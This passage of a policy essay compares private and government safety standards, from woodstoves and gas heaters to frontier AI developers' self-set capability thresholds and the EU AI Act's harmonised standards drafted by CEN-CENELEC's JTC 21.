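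Neither standard dealt with creosote, a tar that builds up in chimneys and causes about 60 per cent of woodstove fires. UL said it had no way to test for creosote, but another laboratory already tested for it. One UL engineer said UL would add a test if the industry asked for one and paid for it. UL regarded creosote as the user's problem, since people can burn dry wood and have their chimneys cleaned.

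The gas heater committee took a similar view of ventilation. An unvented heater releases its exhaust into the room, and most carbon monoxide deaths seemed to happen when people used one without enough fresh air. The committee's standard limited carbon monoxide from clean, well-adjusted heaters, which were seldom the dangerous ones. Between 1960 and 1980 the committee added other requirements, such as better shielding and automatic ignition, that helped push the average price from about $50 to $180. But it refused to require an inexpensive sensor that shuts off the gas when oxygen runs low. Cheit links this refusal to worries about lawsuits, antitrust law and protecting people from their own mistakes.

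The CPSC first wanted to ban the heaters, then required the sensor. It later revoked its rule, after many petitions asked that the federal standard not override other laws. Many states and cities restricted or banned these heaters. Nobody could say how many lives the rule had saved, because the agency's estimate of seventy deaths a year had no clear source.

### Are private standards too lax?

Cheit concluded that the government's standards were more often the stricter ones and were more likely to go too far, but that private standards were not inherently too weak.

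His cases suggest that the same committee can be strict on one question and weak on another. The engineers who dominated the private bodies readily demanded stronger parts and wider safety margins, but they were reluctant to tell managers how to run a business or to require protection for people who misuse a product. Portable generators fit this pattern, since the standards bodies were slow to protect people who ran them indoors. Judging a private safety limit therefore requires checking what the standard leaves to the manager or user, as well as how strict its number is.

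Private bodies also tended to start earlier and revise more often, while agencies usually acted once, after a disaster. The NFPA's work on grain elevators dates to explosions in 1919 and 1921. But private bodies revised a standard only if somebody wanted it. In the 1970s the NFPA's aircraft standard still called for three extinguishers on any aircraft with more than 61 passengers, although jumbo jets were carrying over 300.

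Four pairs of standards are too few to estimate how often private standards are weaker than public ones, and Cheit's selection could have biased the result in either direction. Choosing reputable private bodies makes private standards look better than they are on average. But a regulator is more likely to write its own rule where it sees a gap in the private standard, so private standards may be weakest for the hazards that have both. For example, the sample could not include hazards that UL handled well enough for the CPSC to leave alone.

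Private and public standard setters also reacted to each other. UL rewrote its labels to match most of what the CPSC wanted, and the NFPA strengthened its rules on sparks and overheating when OSHA began considering regulation. Cheit was therefore partly observing how private committees behave under a regulator's scrutiny.

The biggest gap is in the evidence on injuries. Fire departments almost never recorded the type of stove involved or its distance from the wall, and no database separated certified stoves from uncertified ones. Even perfect records would cover only the limits that someone had adopted. To learn how many lives a dust limit of one sixty-fourth of an inch would have saved, researchers would need similar grain elevators operating for years under each limit. The CPSC's generator simulations came closer to such a comparison than most research because they tested two standards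 against the same deaths, but they still relied on assumptions about how people and machines would behave.

### When the government seeks consensus

Federal agencies sometimes use a similar method to write their own rules. In negotiated rulemaking, an agency invites the affected parties to agree on a rule at the start instead of drafting one and waiting for objections. Congress endorsed the procedure in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990.

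*Assessing Consensus*, a 1997 study by the law scholar Cary Coglianese, summarises the hopes for negotiated rulemaking set out in a 1982 report by Philip Harter, its best-known advocate. Harter expected negotiation to reduce conflict, improve the exchange of information, make rulemaking faster and cheaper, and produce more effective and legitimate rules.

Coglianese found that opponents had challenged 6 of the Environmental Protection Agency's 12 negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for the agency's rules in general. He argued that formal negotiation can create new disputes, such as over who should take part or whether the published rule matches what the parties agreed. Government Executive's *Study* (1998) quotes his conclusion that the procedure "so far has not proven itself superior" to ordinary rulemaking at saving time or avoiding litigation.

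Twelve rules is a small sample. If opponents normally challenged 30 per cent of rules, they would still challenge six or more out of twelve by chance about 12 per cent of the time. Agencies also choose which rules to negotiate, so negotiation will look worse than it is if they pick the most contentious ones, and better if they pick those where agreement seems likely. The data therefore give good reason to doubt that negotiation prevents lawsuits, but weaker reason to think that it causes them. The argument continued for years, and Coglianese (2001) responded to Harter at length in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*.

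The time a rule takes to negotiate and the lawsuits it draws are also poor measures of how well it protects people. Parties who can't agree on a number can often agree on a vague phrase such as "concurrently with operations", and nobody has much reason to sue over such a weak requirement. Opponents may sue because a rule is badly drafted or because it is strict.

Harter's claim about information is harder to test by counting cases, but the aircraft extinguishers are a small example. The FAA received the suggestion to require flexible hoses during public comment, when an official thought it was too late to change the rule. Negotiations before the proposal might have given the idea a better chance. However, a member of the NFPA's committee, an airline's fire protection engineer, told the committee about the hose while it was still drafting, and it also decided not to require one.

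## The thresholds that frontier AI developers set for themselves

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models set their first safety thresholds without a standards committee or a regulator's rule to guide them. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a framework in late 2023 that listed dangerous abilities to test for and described what the company would do if a model had them. Leading developers then made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless they reduced it, though each company could choose that point for itself.

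More than a dozen companies had published frameworks by June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry association whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. For example, it might allow no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that a model helps somebody kill 1,000 people. A capability threshold is an ability that requires stronger safeguards once a model has it, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and contagious pathogen.

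Most companies chose capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes them as a compromise. They are easier to measure than risk, and they indicate danger better than the amount of computing used to train a model, which some laws use as a first filter. But a capability threshold alone doesn't account for who will have access to the model or what protections surround it.

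Frameworks therefore usually add a second decision about whether the safeguards make a capable model safe enough to release. As quoted by the Forum, OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and Amazon's is whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, with no number in either phrase.

### Three companies on biological weapons

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of three companies' thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The table combines this comparison with the Forum's account of safeguards.

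| | Anthropic (April 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
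| Upper threshold | Significant help for stronger groups, such as expert-backed teams, to cause far more damage than COVID-19 | Helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or doing all the engineering without people | None published |
| Evidence | Trials of how much the model helps people, plus question sets | Question sets, laboratory troubleshooting tests and attempts by experts to misuse the model | The company's assessment against reference scenarios |
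| What crossing requires | An argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause catastrophe | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | Further safeguards, which may depend on what other developers do |

The companies' lower thresholds look similar, but they use words such as "significant" and "meaningful", so each company decides for itself whether its model has crossed them. A heater standard with the same gap would forbid "significantly hot" handles and let the manufacturer choose how to measure the heat.

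Anthropic ran into this problem in its April 2026 safety report for Claude Opus 4.7. It conceded that its upper threshold, read literally, already described many models. It still judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and it said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well have been right about the danger, but a threshold does little to restrain a company that can reinterpret it after seeing the results.

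Anthropic had used a more exact test in its trials with people. It decided in advance that doubling participants' scores on a weapons-related task would be a warning sign. Claude Opus 4 raised the scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so nobody can tell whether Opus 4.5's true effect was below the threshold of 2.

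Companies have not always resolved doubt in their own favour. OpenAI applied its lower threshold to GPT-5 without definitive evidence that the model had reached it, and Anthropic did the same with Opus 4. Both called this a precaution.

### When models reached the cyber thresholds

The companies' frameworks differ more on cyberattacks. In its earlier policy, Anthropic described the danger but wrote that the exact threshold was not yet clear, and in February 2026 it dropped the category without setting one. Anterola and colleagues compare what happened two months later, when Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a model that could carry out a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified it as "High", added safeguards and restricted some uses to vetted customers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's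 policy required no response because it no longer had a cyber threshold. Anthropic could still take precautions, but outsiders could not hold it to an earlier commitment.

In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that a new model, Astra, had reached "Critical", its highest level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company confirmed on 1 September that Astra was its first Critical model, meaning that with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

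This is good evidence that a company's own threshold can burden the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. However, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, while deciding how to apply it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes the changes as a tightening, but OpenAI could also have loosened the rules without an outside committee's agreement.

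### Why these are not consensus standards

An AI company adopts its framework without a consensus body, so users, insurers and officials have no vote, the company doesn't have to answer objections, and no one can appeal. The closest parallel among the earlier cases is Continental Grain's internal limit on dust. A company can set an internal limit stricter than its rivals would accept and adopt it without years of negotiation, but it can drop the limit just as quickly.

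The Frontier Model Forum isn't a consensus body either, because developers hold every seat. Its June 2025 report describes an emerging consensus on which dangers frameworks should cover: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI that acts autonomously in harmful ways. The members had not agreed on how dangerous a model must be in any of these areas before they would act.

The law gives companies another reason to avoid precise thresholds. Anterola and colleagues note that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, not for breaching a limit common to all developers. A company that promises to act when a model doubles people's scores is easier to catch breaking its promise than one that promises to act when a model gives "significant" help. Cheit suspected that grain companies avoided a dust limit for a similar reason.

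OpenAI (2026) has separated its legal commitments from its wider policy. In May it published a second document explaining how its practices fit California's law and the European code of practice, and kept the older framework as the basis for internal practices that go beyond the law.

### How one developer's safeguards affect another's

Companies must also decide what to compare a new model with. A fixed baseline compares it with the tools available at a set date, such as 2023. A marginal baseline compares it with whatever is available now, including rivals' models. The Forum warns that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer while others continue with weaker safeguards, and that a marginal one permits "risk creep". For example, if each new model raises the yearly risk of a major attack by 5 per cent and every company accepts increases below 10 per cent, no company crosses its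 threshold, but ten releases raise the risk by 63 per cent.

Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without them. As of June 2025, OpenAI could do so only if it confirmed that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announced the change and remained more protective than the rival. Anthropic had a similar clause and promised to press for regulation in that case. Google said its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

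Such clauses are reasonable because a safeguard achieves less if attackers can use another company's model. But they let the least cautious developer influence everyone else's safeguards without a vote. If that developer has no safeguards, the others can keep a promise to remain more protective by doing very little.

### What 166 experts wanted

The white paper *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of experts on who should set thresholds and how. Researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI ran the survey in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. The 166 who took part rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

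| Who should set thresholds? | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts' first choice resembles a balanced consensus body, though the survey didn't cover how such a panel should vote or what should apply if it failed to agree. They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (a score of 1.56). They also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below a limit (1.44).

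Respondents were less sure about quantitative thresholds, for which support averaged only 0.62 and nearly a third were neutral. On average, they agreed that risk thresholds should inform release decisions (1.22), but their average was exactly zero on whether crossing a threshold should automatically block release.

People from the private sector were less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, scoring 0.50 against 1.33 for everyone else. The groups were small, so the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.31 to 1.35. The survey is also a poor guide to wider opinion, because only about 127 people answered the question on who should set thresholds, nearly a third of participants who gave a country were American, and the questions were written on the assumption that thresholds were worth having.

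### Turning company wording into a common threshold

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive minimum thresholds that every developer could accept and outsiders could check. For misuse, they began with the harm a model would add each year. For each kind of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They then added up the extra harm from each kind of attack and multiplied it by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through an online service and 2 for a model that anyone can download. If only vetted customers have access, the factor is below 0.1, and it is 0.001 for low-skilled attackers, who would rarely pass the vetting.

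For ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, they assume that without AI there would be 50,000 attempts a year, half of which would succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would lead to 10 per cent more attempts, and that 60 per cent of the extra attempts would succeed, because Mythos completed 6 of 10 simulated attacks. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Across ten kinds of attack, the added harm totals $67.9 billion a year.

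They compared this total of $67.9 billion with a benchmark of $1 billion, taken from SB 53. To get below the benchmark, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows. They estimated that releasing the model only to vetted customers would achieve this, with $0.32 billion of added harm, but that ordinary safety filters would leave $39.3 billion.

Anterola and colleagues admit that most of these inputs are their own estimates. They chose baseline figures for the ten kinds of attack that add up to $500 billion, an estimate of global cybercrime damage that could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. They had no measurements to support the exposure factors, and they ignored how AI helps defenders. SB 53's $1 billion also refers to damage from one incident, not a year's total.

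Some of the choices make the total too low. For example, the $12 billion covers only new attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from 50 to 60 per cent, that would add another $20 billion.

Other choices could make the total much too high. A second method in the same paper multiplies the chances of completing each stage of an attack, and gives a success rate of 8.4 per cent instead of 60. If that is right, and defenders also cancel out the added phishing and other common crime, the total falls to about $2.8 billion. With the lowest estimate of cybercrime damage, it falls to roughly $0.55 billion, below the benchmark even with public access.

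The calculation also doesn't show where a capability threshold should go. By the same method, a model that failed every simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, mostly through phishing and other common crime. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a simpler threshold, which would require stronger safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated attack. No model released before 2026 had done so.

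Even this threshold depends on the test method. The proposal fixes the software and the amount of text the model may process, because models do better when they can process more text. It also requires testers to fix the number of attempts in advance, but doesn't specify a number. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 50. A developer that prefers to stay below the threshold would therefore argue for 10 attempts rather than 50.

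They could not propose a working threshold for biological weapons. Researchers can count cyberattacks, but sophisticated modern biological attacks are so rare that they have almost no record to check an estimate against. Existing tests also mostly cover knowledge and planning, whereas an attacker has to obtain materials, produce the agent and spread it. If a model raised the chance of successful planning from 50 to 100 per cent, the overall chance of a successful attack would only double, and could remain tiny.

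### Faster progress in AI research

All three companies also have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Faster research could leave less time to deal with every other danger. OpenAI sets its threshold at five times the 2024 rate of progress for several months, Anthropic at double the expected rate, and Google at a substantial acceleration. Anterola and colleagues looked for the "minimum common denominator" and settled on five times the usual rate for at least three months.

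They argue that this is equivalent to Anthropic's threshold. Three months at five times the usual rate produce 15 months' progress, and a year at double the rate produces 24 months' progress, so the gain is 12 months in both cases.

They tested the rule with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, compared with 145 for Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. The increase works out to 43.6 points a year, which is 2.7 times the earlier rate of 16.4, so Anthropic had not crossed the common threshold.

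But the two thresholds are equivalent only at the exact rates they specify. If Anthropic sustained 2.7 times the usual rate for a year, it would make about 20 extra months of progress. That would cross its own threshold, provided that automation was responsible, but would never cross the common one. The method deliberately selects the most permissive company's rule, so the outcome is close to a lowest common denominator. Anterola and colleagues defend this rule as a minimum that companies remain free to exceed. They also acknowledge that it detects an acceleration only after it has happened and doesn't distinguish between automation and extra computing power as the cause.

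### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds because they are easier to evaluate. But they considered regulators the most legitimate actors to define the risk thresholds.

As with the heater limit, technical knowledge gives developers no special authority to decide how much risk other people should accept. They also earn the revenue from a release, while the people exposed to the risk may never use the product. The Forum accepts that the final decision needs public debate and suitable governance as well as developers' judgement.

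Governments have their own weaknesses, as OSHA's frozen limits and the offshore regulator's waivers showed. The law on furniture tip-overs suggests a workable compromise, because Congress set the minimum requirements and a deadline and left the tests to a committee. For AI, a government could set the acceptable level of risk and let a technical body translate it into capability thresholds. The European code of practice instead has developers define their own criteria for accepting a risk.

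If governments take this on, they must also decide which countries take part. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (Kristina Fort, 2024) proposed three options: the countries that signed the declaration at the Seoul summit, a track that joins the United States and other signatories with China, and a process open to every country. Fort wanted government AI safety institutes to contribute to all three, which could run at the same time.

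A small group of like-minded countries would probably agree on a stricter limit sooner, but developers elsewhere could ignore it. Including China would cover more of the leading developers but make bargaining harder. A global process would let countries take part that have no frontier developers but would still suffer from an attack, though under a unanimity rule it would also give the most countries a veto.

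### Is the science ready for fixed numbers?

Developers' main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. The Forum compares AI with aviation, where regulators can set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. AI has a short record, may fail in new ways, and has a very wide range of uses.

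The failure to find a biological threshold and the wide range of possible answers in the cyber calculation both support this argument. A law that capped added cyber harm at $1 billion a year would mostly produce disputes about assumptions.

The argument is much weaker against a fixed test that triggers closer scrutiny. Outsiders can reproduce the result of the simulated network attack without knowing how much damage criminals will do. Anthropic's own trials used a factor of two. Companies also judge risk even when they don't publish a number, because every release implies that somebody found the risk acceptable. Engineers have often set limits before the science was settled, as ASME did with its margin of 5 for boilers. A provisional number can become permanent, as the 1968 workplace limits did, so it needs a review date.

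By November 2026 OpenAI was asking for common numerical limits. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels until they could better understand and monitor their models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him. The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better.

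The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* gives some of OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He acknowledged that the earlier ones had not been obvious in advance.

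Perplexity is therefore precise, like Fisher-Price's 30-degree angle, but its connection to harm is uncertain. A limit of 0.70 could still be a useful point at which to stop and test, but nobody has shown that a model at 0.71 is safe. Developers would also need to use the same test text, since a model's score depends on the text it has to predict. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that the proposal did not settle what developers must achieve before passing a limit, or who would verify it.

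OpenAI has both a safety interest and a commercial interest in common limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it complains that pausing training in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers were following comparable standards. A shared limit would spread that disadvantage across developers. It would also restrain the leading developer first, unless that developer was the first to meet the conditions for continuing, in which case the limit would hold back its rivals. Competitors therefore have reason to examine who chooses the conditions, as well as where the limit is set.

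## European harmonised standards under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The act requires the provider, the company that develops such a system and sells it under its own name, to manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate and secure.

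The act states its requirements for high-risk AI in general terms. Since 1985, EU product laws have usually set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which private European bodies write at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

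### What a company gains by following a standard

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider can instead decide for itself what the act requires and defend that reading if a regulator challenges it. But if it follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission says this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

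Suppose a regulator suspects that a recruitment tool unfairly rejects disabled applicants. If the provider followed a cited standard on data quality, its data is presumed to comply, and the regulator has to show that it breaches the act. If the provider used its own method instead, it has to explain why that method was good enough. The presumption covers only data quality, so it would not help the provider in a dispute about human oversight.

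Most providers will probably follow the standard, because that is cheaper and safer than arguing about general legal wording. For most high-risk uses that the act lists, such as recruitment, the provider also assesses its own compliance without an outside certifier. American boiler makers, by contrast, had to satisfy an inspector as well as the ASME code.

### JTC 21 and what it covers

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The national standards bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye, belong to CEN and CENELEC. These bodies vote on the drafts, under rules that give large countries more weight. They also appoint the committee's experts, who can include employees of American AI companies.

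JTC 21's standards for the act concern high-risk systems, not frontier models. The act would also give a presumption of conformity to general-purpose models that follow harmonised standards, but no such standards exist. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested any. The Commission instead relies on a code of practice for those models, and following the code does not give a company the presumption.

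A frontier model can still fall within the scope of JTC 21's work if somebody builds a high-risk system with it. If a company turns a chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, the standards will apply to the ranking tool. They will deal with risks such as discrimination against applicants, but are unlikely to cover in much detail whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon.

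### The complaint about who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 about how the Commission oversees JTC 21. It argued that a few large companies dominated the committee, and that "Big Tech firms in particular" had too many members on it. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

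The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics on whom the members represented. It cited a JTC 21 task group's March 2025 questionnaire, which indicated that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

Both claims could be partly true, depending on how the survey counted consultants. Suppose that of 100 experts, 45 come from industry, 40 come from universities, public authorities and civil society, and 15 are independent. Industry is then in the minority, but if ten of the independents are consultants working for AI companies, its share is really 55 per cent. ANSI's rules classify consultants according to who pays them. JTC 21's internal platform lists no affiliation for experts except the national body that appointed them, so even the Commission officials with access cannot check who the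 consultants work for.

The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence. National bodies cast the votes, and a company that can pay three people to work on drafts full time will probably affect the text more than a charity whose one expert attends when she can.

Public money offsets some of this disadvantage. The EU pays an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 to an environmental coalition and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for work on all kinds of standards. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and Small Business Standards chairs the group that drafts the risk management standard. Chairing a group can be useful, as Fisher-Price's chairmanship of the infant sleeper subcommittee showed, but small AI firms may also want requirements that are cheap to meet.

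Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the balance of interests. Under CEN-CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the bodies involved in the work. The code of conduct also bars participants who use information from outside the official minutes from revealing who said it, or whom that person works for, without consent. These rules can help people speak frankly and change their minds, but they also make it hard to find out whether a company weakened a requirement that its own product would have failed.

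In a reply that the Commission attached to its own, CEN-CENELEC said that anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry. They added that they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, including through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

The Commission rejected most of the complainant's proposals. It argued that conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups would exclude the companies that build AI systems, whose expertise the committee needed. This is a good argument against banning industry members but not against naming their employers. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that the public interest required access to them. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of the law only when the Official Journal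 cites it, so the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts or minutes. Access at that point comes too late for the public to influence the limit.

In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, sided at least partly with the complainant and asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She cannot force the Commission to comply.

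### Why the standards were late

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline to August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt measures to speed up the work |
| July 2026 | A new EU law postpones the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard takes effect |
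| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts |

JTC 21 missed both of the Commission's deadlines. The first request came 14 months before the EU published the final act, so JTC 21 started work while the text could still change. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

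The committee also couldn't simply adopt international standards. The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, unsuitable because its concept of risk differed fundamentally from the act's. The AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas a general management standard may treat risk as anything that could stop an organisation from reaching its goals. For example, a discriminatory recruitment tool might pose a risk to applicants but not to the company that sells it.

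Conflict between members may also have contributed to the delay, as in Simcoe's study of internet standards, but the technical and legal problems could explain much of it on their own.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. It cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally falls under the act only if its design later changes significantly, though stricter rules apply to systems for public authorities. The postponement therefore gives companies more time to market systems that may never have to comply.

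If the committee did not finish a standard in time, companies were supposed to face the unpleasant prospect of obeying the act without one. When the committee missed its deadlines, legislators instead postponed the date the duties start, which suits a provider that would rather have no duties. Nobody has shown that members stalled to get a delay, but the postponement may weaken the next deadline. Legislators tried to prevent that by choosing fixed dates that do not depend on when the standards are ready.

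The Commission could also have prepared a substitute, since Article 41 of the act lets it write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate. But it told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning any, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Furniture makers had faced a much firmer threat, because the CPSC had already finished its own rule.

### Publication without a second vote

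National members normally vote twice on a European standard. They vote and comment on a draft during the public enquiry, the committee revises it, and they then hold a formal vote on the final text. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC allowed the AI standards to skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. They also asked JTC 21 to create a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) adds that the boards had paused new projects unrelated to the Commission's request a few weeks earlier.

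The main criticism of the faster procedure is that a standard could take effect before the committee has considered the objections to it, although consensus requires considering them first. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that when members skip the formal vote, the committee will deal with their enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

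The faster procedure also reduces members' bargaining power. Suppose 24 countries vote on a draft at the enquiry, 18 in favour and six against, and six of the supporters ask for a minimum level of protection. Normally, if JTC 21 ignored the request, those six could vote against the final text. Only half the countries would then support it, less than the 55 per cent that CEN requires, and the draft would fail. Under the faster procedure, the countries have already approved the draft at the enquiry. A country that wants changes has to vote against it then, before knowing whether the committee would have agreed to them.

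CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. They said they had consulted the consumer, environmental, labour and small-business organisations, the working groups would see each draft before the enquiry, and the enquiry would remain open to everyone. These are real safeguards, and companies arguably need an imperfect standard before their duties begin more than a perfect one afterwards. But they could rely on the imperfect edition for as long as the Commission kept it in the Official Journal.

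### The first finished standard

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first of the requested standards to reach the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates its approval to June 2026, while Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, dates its adoption to 12 July. These dates may refer to different steps. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) confirmed its publication at the end of July, and the Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October.

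It is less clear whether members held a formal vote. A catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) marks the stage "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" as complete on 11 June, which suggests they did. But the entry doesn't give a vote count, and the label may be the catalogue's standard name for final approval.

A quality management system is a company's set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet Article 17 of the act, which requires such a system, but its product's risks are not presumed to be acceptable under Article 9. Good procedures can help a company notice a dangerous product only if the company follows them, and some offshore drillers did not follow theirs.

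### How much risk is acceptable?

Article 9 requires the provider to identify and reduce the risks that a high-risk system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must then judge whether the remaining risk, called residual risk, is acceptable. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The final act requires reduction as far as "technically feasible", a phrase the European Parliament had proposed. Neither version sets a level at which residual risk becomes acceptable.

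CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), JTC 21's draft standard prEN 18228, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but its scope states that it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The draft treats risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. It has separate requirements for judging individual risks and the overall risk that remains, and it makes the provider's management responsible for the policy for setting the criteria.

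Suppose two companies sell systems that decide which hospital patients need urgent attention. One company accepts one missed emergency per 10,000 patients, and the other accepts one per 1,000. In a hospital that sees 50,000 patients a year, the first system may miss 5 emergencies and the second 50. If both companies can justify their criteria and show that their systems meet them, both might comply with the standard. Regulators could still challenge the second company, but they would have no figure in the standard to cite.

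The requirement to judge overall risk is still useful, because a provider that checked each risk on its own could miss the combined risk. If the first company's system could seriously harm patients in ten separate ways, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one such harm is about 1 in 1,000.

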